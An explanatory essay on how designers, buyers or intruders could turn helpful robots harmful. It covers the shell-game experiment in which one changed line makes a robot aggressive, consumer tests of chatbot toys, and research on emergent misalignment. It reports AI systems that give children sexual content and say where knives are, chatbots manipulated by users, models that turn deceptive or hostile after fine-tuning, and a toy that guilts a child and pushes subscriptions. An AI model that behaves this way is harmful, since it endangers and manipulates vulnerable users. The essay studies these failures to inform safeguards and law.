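# Preventing Unscrupulous Designers from Building Unethical Robots

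## What an unethical robot is and who might build one

Robots that care for people, drive them or keep them company need some ability to predict what those people will do and what they want. An unethical robot is one that works against the people it affects, and it can use that same ability to do so. For example, after a few months in an elderly woman's home, a companion robot may have records showing that she is loneliest after supper, worries about falling, and accepts most of its suggestions. The robot can use this information to remind her about her pills at the hour when she is most likely to take them. Its maker can also use the same sensors and predictions to have the robot offer her a fall-alarm subscription at that hour, then a more expensive one, and show a sad face if that increases sales.

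The woman is invented, but engineers have produced the same problem on a small scale. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made a helpful laboratory robot competitive, and then aggressive, by changing a single line of code. They concluded that engineering cannot stop people from building unethical robots and that law is needed. They had in mind "unscrupulous designers", a term that covers any person or company that knowingly builds, sells or alters a robot so that it works against the people it affects.

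Robot ethics and machine ethics both deal with this problem. Robot ethics studies the moral questions that robots raise, including the duties of those who design, sell and use them. Machine ethics tries to make machines choose their actions by moral rules or values. Whether a company may sell subscriptions to a lonely woman through a robot she trusts is a question for robot ethics, while writing software to stop the robot from doing so is machine ethics. Even if the software works, the moral question remains, because somebody still has to decide which rules go in. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine's good behaviour always traces back to its designers, its users or the regulators, whereas a person may behave well for reasons of their own.

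The philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. An implicit ethical agent, such as a robot lawnmower that stops its blades when somebody lifts it, avoids bad outcomes because of how engineers built it, without representing any moral rule. An explicit ethical agent holds ethical rules in a usable form and applies them to a situation to choose an action. The laboratory robot above is one, as is any "ethical robot" in Vanderelst and Winfield's sense, meaning a robot that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and chooses among them by moral rules. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. Nobody has built one, but Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, is a fictional example. Moor also described a wider class, ethical impact agents, which covers any machine that affects people for good or ill, whether or not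 anyone meant it to, and so includes nearly every robot on sale.

These classes describe the mechanisms a robot has, and having more of them does not make a robot more ethical. The companion robot could have a detailed model of its owner's welfare and still sell the owner things that harm it.

### Where a constraint can sit

An ethical constraint is any limit on a robot's behaviour meant to protect people. Where engineers put it largely determines who can remove it later.

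The simplest place to limit a robot is in its hardware, or in fixed software close to it. A weak motor cannot crush a hand, whatever the program commands, and a robot without a camera cannot film a bedroom. Speech can have a fixed limit too. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe Hello Barbie, a Mattel doll from 2015 that sent a child's voice to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so the doll could not improvise. Mattel withdrew it after a backlash over hacking and privacy. Fixed limits are easy to inspect and hard to bypass by persuading the robot, but they also prevent some useful work, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone is too weak to lift a patient.

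A separate rule-checking module is more flexible. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. In Vanderelst and Winfield's version, the Ethical Layer, the software generates possible actions, predicts the outcome of each for the robot and the person, scores those predictions against ethical rules, and blocks an action or forces one. Charisi and colleagues describe another design that uses a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would break, and the program chooses the action that is least bad according to the ranking. The advantage of such modules is that people can read the rules. An engineer can even apply model checking, an automatic method that checks every possible run of a program against a formal requirement. The drawback is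 that someone who can find all the rules in one place may also be able to rewrite them.

Constraints can also be built into the model that controls the robot, through its training or through written instructions that the maker adds. A toymaker might take a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, whose developer has already trained it to avoid certain topics, and add an instruction that the user is five years old. Charisi and colleagues mention an earlier system, built without a language model, that learned ethical preferences from pairs of actions in which the better one was marked. A trained system can handle situations that nobody listed in advance, but no one can point to a line of code that contains the rule. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues thought such systems hard to certify and probably unsuitable for critical uses, though companies have since put them into teddy bears.

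### Who makes a robot unethical

People discussing how to stop unethical robots keep returning to four instruments. A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces with penalties. A standard is an agreed technical document on how to design or test a product, and following it is voluntary unless a law requires it. Certification is a check, usually by an outside body, that a product or person meets stated requirements. Liability is responsibility for harm that has already happened, normally met by paying money. How well each instrument works depends on who is making the robot unethical, and at least five kinds of people can do that.

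A careless company intends no harm, but it wants to be first to market and does not want to pay for testing. It takes an off-the-shelf model designed for adults, gives it a short set of instructions and works to a launch date. It is probably the easiest of the five to deter, because it gains nothing from the harm itself. A compulsory test before sale would catch many of its robot's faults, and a supplier or shop might get them fixed by threatening to drop the company.

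A company that exploits its users gains from the harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, the later conference version of their paper, imagine a manufacturer that adds subtle bad behaviour to its robots to profit from naive or vulnerable users, and they compare it with the Volkswagen diesel scandal. They hold that no technical step would reduce this risk. That seems right for any step under the company's own control, since the company writes the rules, holds the keys and sends out the updates. They look instead to the fear of a ruined reputation and some encouragement from standards such as BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design. These are weak safeguards, because a reputation suffers only if somebody finds out, and a robot that sells slightly harder to lonely people on weekday evenings would be difficult to catch. Penalties larger than the profit,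 and outside access to the robot's records, would be stronger deterrents.

A malicious builder wants the harm itself, or uses it to gain money or power. Charisi and colleagues list many candidates, including militaries, governments, criminals who want a machine to take the risk for them, doomsday cults and, less seriously, villains who want to take over the world. They do not estimate how common any of these are. The gravest case is an armed robot. A malicious builder can start from a commercial robot or assemble one from parts, and has no reason to submit it for certification. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) considered requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server or stop working, but judged that this would be unlikely to deter a determined designer. That leaves criminal law and controls on parts, software and exports.

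A buyer can modify a robot in his own home, which gives him a large advantage over any regulator. He may want to remove an annoying limit or spy on someone he lives with, and sometimes he only needs a settings page to do it. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a user or support engineer could move the settings out of the safe range, by mistake or on purpose, and they would remove adjustable ethics settings altogether. Charisi and colleagues, who include Winfield, are less worried and suggest that the user of a care robot might reasonably choose how much privacy she wants. The two positions are compatible if users can adjust only a small set of options, such as privacy preferences, and can't change the limits that protect other people. Locks will deter casual buyers, and shifting liability to whoever made the change should deter some of the rest.

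An outside intruder tampers with a robot they neither built nor bought. Intruders may be after theft, extortion or mischief, and their methods range from using stolen keys to talking to the robot. In March 2016 strangers taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch. Charisi and colleagues use the episode to show that people can manipulate a system without technical knowledge. Vanderelst and Winfield rank malicious hacking as the most serious risk, and imagine an attacker changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption and server checks would slow such an attacker down, but Vanderelst and Winfield concede that someone prepared to steal the keys would probably get through. Criminal penalties matter only if the police can find the intruder.

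### The AI toys of 2025 and 2026

A commercial case from late 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell carelessness from exploitation. For the 2025 edition of an annual report on unsafe toys by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, Murray and colleagues bought four toys with AI chatbots. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Curio's Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket unrelated to the xAI model of that name, was sold for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels, was for ages 5 to 10. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test. Kumma cannot move, so it is only loosely a robot, but the same model in a body with arms would have the same fault.

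The researchers looked at the toys' content, privacy, parental controls and features that keep a child playing. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge the mature topics or send the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. The toys handled questions about dangerous objects less well. With the user's age set to five, Miko 3 said where matches and plastic bags were likely to be. Kumma did the same for matches, plastic bags, knives and pills. When the researchers switched Kumma to another model, Mistral Large, which any buyer could do from a web page, it explained step by step how to light a match.

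Kumma's safeguards failed in long conversations. After a researcher raised a single sexual topic, the bear went into explicit detail and introduced new sexual themes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and the toys' answers varied between sessions, so the tests show what Kumma could say but not how often a child would hear it. OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Miko 3 was less able to drift in this way because it appeared to retain almost nothing from one prompt to the next.

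Miko 3's problem was closer to that of the companion robot and the elderly woman. After each exchange, its screen offered four suggestions, and the fourth sometimes led to content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, whether or not the family had one. Children earned "gems" for daily use. When a researcher asked the robot how it would feel if the researcher left, it said it would be very sad. When told that the user wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed the video to draw children back. Testers will often have this problem because they can observe what a robot does, but not whether its maker was careless or intended to exploit users.

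Before the report came out on 13 November 2025, OpenAI had pointed the researchers to its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe. A day after publication, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the suspension to NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025). FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily stopped selling all its products and had begun a company-wide safety audit, as Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reported. By December Kumma was on sale again. PIRG found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to that month's news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). R.J. Cross, one of the report's writers,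 welcomed the suspension but told reporters that AI toys were "still practically unregulated" and that removing one product was far from a systemic fix.

PIRG's tests of seven toys a year later, reported in November 2026, support her view. Kumma and Miko 3 had both improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026), and parents could now turn off Miko 3's chatbot. But other makers' toys had the same fault, including the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which failed for the second time in two years. The Bunny and the $120 GoLabs AI Panda both gave sexually explicit answers, and the Panda also gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

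Cross said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40. The Panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a small child could be exposed to whatever topics an older sibling had led it into. The results were worse on dangerous objects alone. A representative of PIRG's Maryland branch said that all seven toys told users where to find them, according to Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026).

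Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down their listings for the two worst toys. The products named in the publicity were fixed, but other makers repeated the mistake. The model provider and the shops were enforcing their own policies. That can reach a careless company, but it would do little about a maker that runs its own model and sells from its own website. The law may be starting to address these toys. ToyNews Online's blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

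### How many robots

Toys are at the cheap end of the robot market, and Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China. Manufacturers are now producing larger robots in quantity too. An official of China's industry ministry, cited by Global Times (2026), said the country produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year. The research company Counterpoint put worldwide shipments of four-legged robots at about 35,000 in the same six months. Chinese manufacturers accounted for nearly 90% of that market, and Unitree Robotics alone for 37%, as 1news.az's *China introduces restrictions on robot exports* reported. The two totals are not directly comparable, because one covers production in a single country and the other covers worldwide shipments, and neither shows how many robots went into homes.

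Because supply is so concentrated in China, Chinese rules will matter to buyers elsewhere. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, which the government treats as having both civilian and military uses. The industry ministry also plans to seek public comment on a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to Global Times, the standard would require a tamper-proof identifier on every robot, let users turn off its emotional mode with one touch, and bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. A humanoid that put on a sad face to sell an old woman a subscription might well break that last rule, but an inspector would have to show that it was doing so.

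## How a small change turns an ethical robot into a harmful one

Vanderelst and Winfield made a laboratory robot act against its user by changing one step between its sensors and its actions. The robot is simple enough for a reader to follow every step and find the one they changed.

Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment copies the shell game, a street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. They imagine a player who brings a robot called Walter, which sees through the cups and points to the right one. To help her, Walter must predict what she will do, including that she will take its advice. It must also represent in some way that she would rather win than lose.

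### The shell game with two robots

The researchers staged the game with two NAO humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall. A red one stood in for the human player and a blue one was her assistant. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and had two marked spots on the floor, left and right, which served as buttons that a robot pressed by walking onto them. Before each trial, the researchers picked one button as correct and told only the assistant which it was. They also set the player walking towards either the correct button or the wrong one. According to Winfield's 2016 article for Robohub, the assistant stood between the buttons and had no destination of its own.

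Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets and measured both robots' positions 30 times a second, so the assistant did not have to find the player with its own cameras. A desktop computer used those measurements to control the robots over a wireless link.

The assistant's decisions came from the Ethical Layer, which the two researchers had designed for earlier experiments. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) starts from an ordinary robot controller with three levels. The top level sets long-term goals such as delivering a package, the middle one breaks a goal into tasks such as opening a door, and the lowest turns tasks into movements. The Ethical Layer is a fourth level that checks the other three. Engineers could instead spread its functions through the existing levels, as the human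 brain probably does. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the layer separate so that it could catch a bad action at the last moment and engineers could examine and formally verify it on its own.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a forerunner of the layer called a "consequence engine". It ran on small, simple robots and simulated every available action before choosing one. The robot normally avoided bumping into people, but it could choose to bump into one if that would keep somebody from falling into a hole.

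For the shell game, the layer had three modules, which ran about once a second. The generation module listed five actions for the assistant: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button.

The prediction module then worked out where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed the player was heading for whichever button lay closer to her direction of travel, and extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. Both robots ran an obstacle-avoidance program that stopped them when they came within 0.5 m of each other, so the module predicted that both would stop if their paths came that close. It also assumed that the player would always believe the assistant and abandon her own choice for any button it pointed at.

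Finally, the evaluation module gave each predicted outcome a desirability value, q. It made the assistant carry out the action with the highest q if the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

### From distances to decisions

The evaluation module calculates one q for the player and another for the assistant, using the same formula:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the wrong button, and β = 10 and t = 0.25 are constants. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, with q close to 0 at the wrong button, exactly 0.5 at 0.25 m, and close to 1 from about 0.7 m. A larger β would make the curve steeper, and a larger t would move its midpoint further from the button. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same values in 2017 and said they had chosen them arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results.

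Changing only one line of the program turns the ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. That line sets the score of an action, which is the player's q in the ethical robot, the assistant's own q in the competitive robot, and the negative of the player's q in the aggressive robot.

An example shows how much that line matters. It assumes that the buttons are 1.5 m apart, because Vanderelst and Winfield do not give the distance. At the wrong button, a player has d = 0 and q = 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.076. At the correct button, she has d = 1.5 and q = 1/(1 + e^−12.5), or about 1.000.

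Suppose also that the assistant stands midway between the buttons, that the player starts 1.5 m in front of it, and that the assistant can reach either button before she does. The last assumption is reasonable, since in the 2017 experiments the assistant's top speed was about 0.08 m per second and the other robot's about 0.03. An assistant that stays where it is ends up 0.75 m from the wrong button, with a q of 0.993. If it walks to the wrong button and blocks the player, she stops 0.5 m short, with a q of 0.924. The full set of scores is then:

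| Assistant's action | Player heads for correct button: player's q | Assistant's q | Player heads for wrong button: player's q | Assistant's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.076 | 0.993 |
| Walk to correct button | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 |
| Walk to wrong button | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| Point at correct button | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Point at wrong button | 0.076 | 0.993 | 0.076 | 0.993 |

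The ethical robot looks for the action with the highest value of the player's q. When she is heading for the wrong button, that action is pointing at the correct one. When she is already heading for the correct button, four of the five actions tie at 1.000.

The competitive robot maximizes its own q by walking to the correct button whatever the player does. If she is heading there too, the robot arrives first and she has to stop.

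The aggressive robot chooses the action that minimizes the player's q. If she is heading for the correct button, only pointing at the wrong one does this. If she is already heading for the wrong button, she will lose whether the robot does nothing, walks to the correct button or points at the wrong one, so those three actions tie.

The real robots' behavior matched these scores in all six conditions. The ethical robot left a player alone when she was heading for the correct button and waved its arm to redirect her when she was not. The competitive robot went to the correct button both times, blocking the player when she was heading there and leaving her to lose when she was not. The aggressive robot redirected a player who was heading for the correct button to the wrong one, and stood still when she was already heading for the wrong one.

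The real robot did nothing in both conditions where the formula produces a tie, and the published rule does not explain why. Going by the scores alone, an ethical robot could have walked to the correct button and blocked the player from reaching it, which would have lowered her q only in the fifth decimal place. Perhaps the program takes the first action on its list when several are equal. Or perhaps it used the stricter threshold from the 2017 version, in which the best action had to beat the next best by at least 0.2, so the robot stayed put when there was a tie. But in this example the stricter threshold would have stopped the ethical robot from pointing, since pointing beats blocking by only 0.076. The looser threshold never rules anything out in this example, because the list always contains one action that ends at the correct button and one that ends at the wrong button, so the gap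 is always about 0.924, well above the required 0.2.

The ties also show a gap in the robot's ethics. The formula measures only distance from the wrong button, so a player whom the robot blocks from the correct button scores practically the same as one who reaches it. The "ethical" robot therefore has almost no incentive to let the player win, although it does keep her from losing.

### What the experiment supports

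Vanderelst and Winfield draw a general argument from these results. To help someone deliberately, a robot has to predict how each of its actions will affect her and rank the outcomes by how good they are for her. A robot that can do this can also choose the worst outcome, so anyone who builds a robot that can help on purpose has also built most of a robot that can harm on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising" for this reason.

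The published traces show three replications in each condition, 18 runs in total. The small number of trials matters less than usual because the argument rests almost entirely on logic. The runs are enough to show that the change works on real robots with imperfect measurements, but not how often it would fail in a cluttered room or with worse tracking.

The researchers were altering their own program, so they knew which line to change and had permission to change it. The phrase "a single line of code" describes only the size of the edit, and a stranger would first have to get into the robot and find the line. The claim is also hard for other researchers to check directly. In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield left "XXX" where the address of the data and code should be, and the 2018 conference paper has no link, although they did publish the data and code for the 2017 study. The formula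 is simple enough for someone else to rebuild the robot, but they would have to guess how it handles ties.

Another weakness is that the player, a red robot, was very easy to fool. It always went where the other robot pointed, as the prediction module assumed it would. A person who lost twice by following the robot's advice would probably stop taking it, and the aggressive robot could then do them little harm.

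A home robot might keep its owner's trust for longer. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, points out that a care robot will probably have a model of its elderly owner, while she has no model of the robot, or a mistaken one. If the harm is small and comes late, such as a subscription that costs slightly too much, she may never connect it with the robot's advice.

The game is also too simple to show that a harmful robot needs the machinery of an ethical one. The competitive robot's score does not depend on the player, and it uses its predictions about her only to foresee a collision. A robot with no model of people could walk to the correct button just as well if somebody told it which one to choose. Even the aggressive robot could do without such a model, because always pointing at the wrong button would make an obedient player lose just as many games. The experiment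 shows that machinery made for helping is sufficient for doing harm, but whether it is necessary depends on the setting. It would be far more useful to a swindler in a home, where the right moment and the right words vary from person to person, than in a game with two buttons.

Other researchers have used predictions of this kind to make robots deceive, without starting from an ethical robot. Winfield describes a robot by Gray and Breazeal that simulated its own possible actions and how a human would perceive them, then chose ones that would give the human a false belief about what it was doing. Wagner and Arkin had two robots play hide and seek, and the hider sent the seeker false information.

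The danger seems to come mainly from predicting how people will respond, which many useful robots have to do. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 paper mentions a shop robot that predicts when a customer is open to an approach, and a nursing robot called RIBA that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her out of bed. Someone could use the first to target the customers who find it hardest to say no, and the second to find the most painful way to lift a patient. Such robots would still make these predictions without ethical rules.

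Vanderelst and Winfield argued in 2018 that explicit ethics makes matters worse. They say a robot without it is harder to turn into a weapon, whereas an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules that an attacker can target. That is true of their own robot, which could already plan and predict, and had a single number to reverse. But it would be equally true of a sales robot that chose its actions by a single customer satisfaction score, because the weakness comes from letting one score decide everything, whether or not anyone calls that score ethical.

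The same change works on another robot only if that robot can predict how its actions affect people, rank the outcomes, and take harmful actions. Harmful actions are hard to remove in advance because the same action can help in one situation and harm in another. The robot's list of actions includes pointing left and pointing right, and each is the helpful choice about half the time because the correct button changes from trial to trial. Similarly, a care robot that can remind its owner to take a pill can also remind her at the wrong hour. An ethical robot never has any reason to point at the wrong button, and without that option the aggressive robot would have been harmless to a player who was heading for the correct one. In the worked example, the remaining actions all score about the same, so the 0.2 threshold would have stopped the robot from doing anything.

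Protecting the scoring line would not be enough either, because the assistant learns which button is correct from an outside source. If somebody gives the ethical robot the wrong answer, it will misdirect the player exactly as the aggressive one does, even though its program is unchanged.

The edit may not be as small in other designs. In the 2017 experiments, the score depended first on the human's safety and then, if she was safe enough, on whether the robot had obeyed her and how safe the robot itself was. A minus sign in front of that score would have favoured disobedience and damage to the robot as well as harm to the human, so a saboteur who only wanted to hurt her would have had to edit more carefully. Fixed limits in the hardware would still apply after such an edit, and a robot with no separate score has no such line to change.

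### Robots run by large trained models

A robot might use one large trained model to turn camera images and spoken requests into actions. If such a robot predicts and ranks outcomes, it does so somewhere in billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so nobody can reverse the ranking by typing a minus sign. An unscrupulous builder could instead rewrite the instructions that the maker adds to the model, which may be only a few sentences long, or fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

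Experiments suggest that fine-tuning a language model can change its behavior far beyond what the training examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training examples were programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples.

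The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, the model that later ran in the Kumma teddy bear, and in a programming version of the Chinese model Qwen. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user in them asked for insecure code for teaching. In the second case, the code was just as flawed and only the reason for writing it was different, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that slips flaws into people's programs.

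How often this happens depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behavior, and would still be alarming in a product that talks to its owner all day.

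Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. They asked each model the original eight questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before retraining, 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code also lowered GPT-4o's score from 93.2 to 67.7 and the scores of two Qwen models from 93.1 to 61.0 and from 88.8 to 53.5. The Qwen models also dropped by about 11 and 5 points after training on secure code, so part of their decline probably came from the retraining itself rather than from the flaws in the code.

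Costa and Vicente also gave the models 228 general-knowledge questions and found no statistically detectable drop in performance after the insecure-code training. Similarly, in the shell game, the aggressive robot had as much information about the player as the ethical one. But the minus sign made the robot reliably do the opposite of helping, while the retrained models behaved worse in ways that were much harder to predict. When GPT-4o played 100 different characters and answered a questionnaire about morality, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after the insecure-code training, compared with 48% after training on secure code. In all four models, repeated answers to the same question, in the same character, also varied more.

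The effect also does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models, with up to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on secure and on insecure code. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. In one, the speaker had been betrayed by someone they trusted. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker went after the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both of two training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Another AI model scored the completions and agreed only moderately with a second AI judge, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

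In many cases the developer could have avoided the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code well before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early could avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. With DeepSeek-V3.1, that meant stopping at step 8 of 40. They could not save copies of GPT-4o this way, but training it much more slowly removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

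Their results for medical advice, which is closer to what a care robot would give, are less comforting. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models gave worse answers on the same 240 sentences, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the new skill. Some of those sentences were about safety and welfare, which overlapped with the training, so the lower scores do not prove that the models became worse in unrelated ways. Seven of the 12 also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness, which was further from the training material.

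Rao, Gong and colleagues are more sceptical of emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They reproduced it while training models alternately on bad and good examples, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of that quick recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. These results weaken both the evidence that emergent misalignment is robust and the hope that it is easy to undo. Dubiński and colleagues also found that models can pass the standard tests after corrective training and still misbehave when a question resembles their original training data.

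Together, the experiments support a limited version of Vanderelst and Winfield's claim for large trained models. A small amount of retraining can make a helpful model harmful while leaving its knowledge mostly intact, but the result varies with the model, the training data and the length of training. An unscrupulous designer who wanted a precise kind of harm would find retraining imprecise, and might do better with a few lines of written instructions.

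The experiments above all measured text, and a model that gives harmful answers won't necessarily make a robot act harmfully. However, researchers have induced robots run by language models to do so. Retraining can also make a robot harmful by accident, whereas anyone who adds a minus sign to the scoring rule in the shell game knows what it will do. For example, a company that fine-tunes a companion robot on thousands of pushy sales conversations, intending only to sell more subscriptions, might also make it careless about its owner's pills.

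## Whether to give a robot its own ethical rules

A designer deciding whether to give a robot its own ethical rules has roughly three options: rely on fixed safety limits, add explicit ethical rules that the robot applies to each situation, or control the robot with a trained model that follows written principles.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) argue that a robot's own ethical reasoning becomes important when ethicists cannot write one fully specific rule for it and nobody can list in advance all the morally different situations it will face. An automated factory doesn't meet this test, however complicated its machinery. Detecting a person on the production floor may be difficult, but the system then only has to shut down. A care robot may meet the test, because it may have to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse her medicine.

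### What each option protects and how it fails

Fixed limits are enough for factory robots. They make a robot somewhat less useful, but they protect people from the physical harms that engineers can foresee. They fail when keeping to the limit is the wrong thing to do. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Fabio Fossa imagines a very ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her care robot goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. The robot breaks no safety rule, but many people would say it wrongs her.

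Explicit rules can handle some of these conflicts. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build robots that follow learned ethical principles, see a conflict between respecting the person's choice and preventing harm. If the doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, they would have it call the doctor and not bring the wine.

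Erica Neely, another contributor to the *Responses*, thinks the answer depends on the robot's job. If the person accepted the robot as a carer, it should probably refuse to fetch the glass. If it is only there to help with physical tasks, it should fetch it. In palliative care, even a robot carer might reasonably bring the glass.

A robot with explicit rules can treat these cases differently, but people have to agree on the rules, and the robot has to recognise the facts they depend on. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a care robot that has to consider how frail a person is and whether a nurse is in the room when it judges risk. If the robot gets those facts wrong, it will make a bad decision even if its rules are good.

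A trained model needs less of this work in advance. The maker might write "respect the user's choices unless serious harm is likely" and leave the model to apply that to the wine, the medicine or a case nobody thought of. But the model's behavior is harder to predict, because an engineer can find out how it will apply the principle only by testing it on many cases. The model may also lose its safeguards in a long conversation, as the Kumma bear did, or after a little retraining.

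A designer can combine these options. Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. It can let an impatient user steer and choose the speed, because independence matters to them, but it takes back control if they are about to hit someone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a more ambitious combination, which would add an explicit theory of moral reasons to a system that learns by trial and reward. The system would work out its obligations from those reasons and keep its behaviour in line with them.

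### The case for ethical robots

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the best-known case for ethical robots in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). Ordinary product safety works because the maker knows roughly what the product will do. A robot that does many jobs, far from its designers, will encounter situations they did not foresee. Wallach and Allen concluded that such a robot must consider the harm its actions could cause when choosing what to do. They added that words like "knowledge" might apply to machines only as metaphors.

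The Andersons add that ethics involves more than avoiding harm. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car, but a simple ban on hitting people would forbid this. They also argue that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that a machine need not have this bias.

Their program GenEth learns principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a test in which the Andersons showed the program's decisions to five ethicists, who agreed with 75% to 100% of them, depending on the subject. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The panel was small, and its agreement shows only that the program's decisions match those of ethicists. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz also object that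 such tests ignore the reasoning behind a decision.

The Andersons would not let a machine act alone where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. This limit makes their proposal safer but excludes many of the cases in which a robot would most need ethical reasoning.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the first practical "ethical governor", a mechanism that restrains or blocks a robot's unethical actions. He intended it for military robots, and argued that machines following the laws of war would not rape or pillage as soldiers sometimes do. He did not test the original governor on a real robot. Later, he and two colleagues built one into a robot that watches a patient talk to a healthcare adviser. In one of the four test scenarios, the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine, and the robot warns that the patient has reacted badly to it before.

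As of 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. In their view, these experiments showed that a minimally ethical robot is possible in principle, but the work was far from practical use.

### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter entitled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* reprints it along with a longer document that sets out the research its signatories wanted. That document names four technical aims:

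- Verification means showing that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still behave in unwanted ways.
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct or stop the system once it is running.

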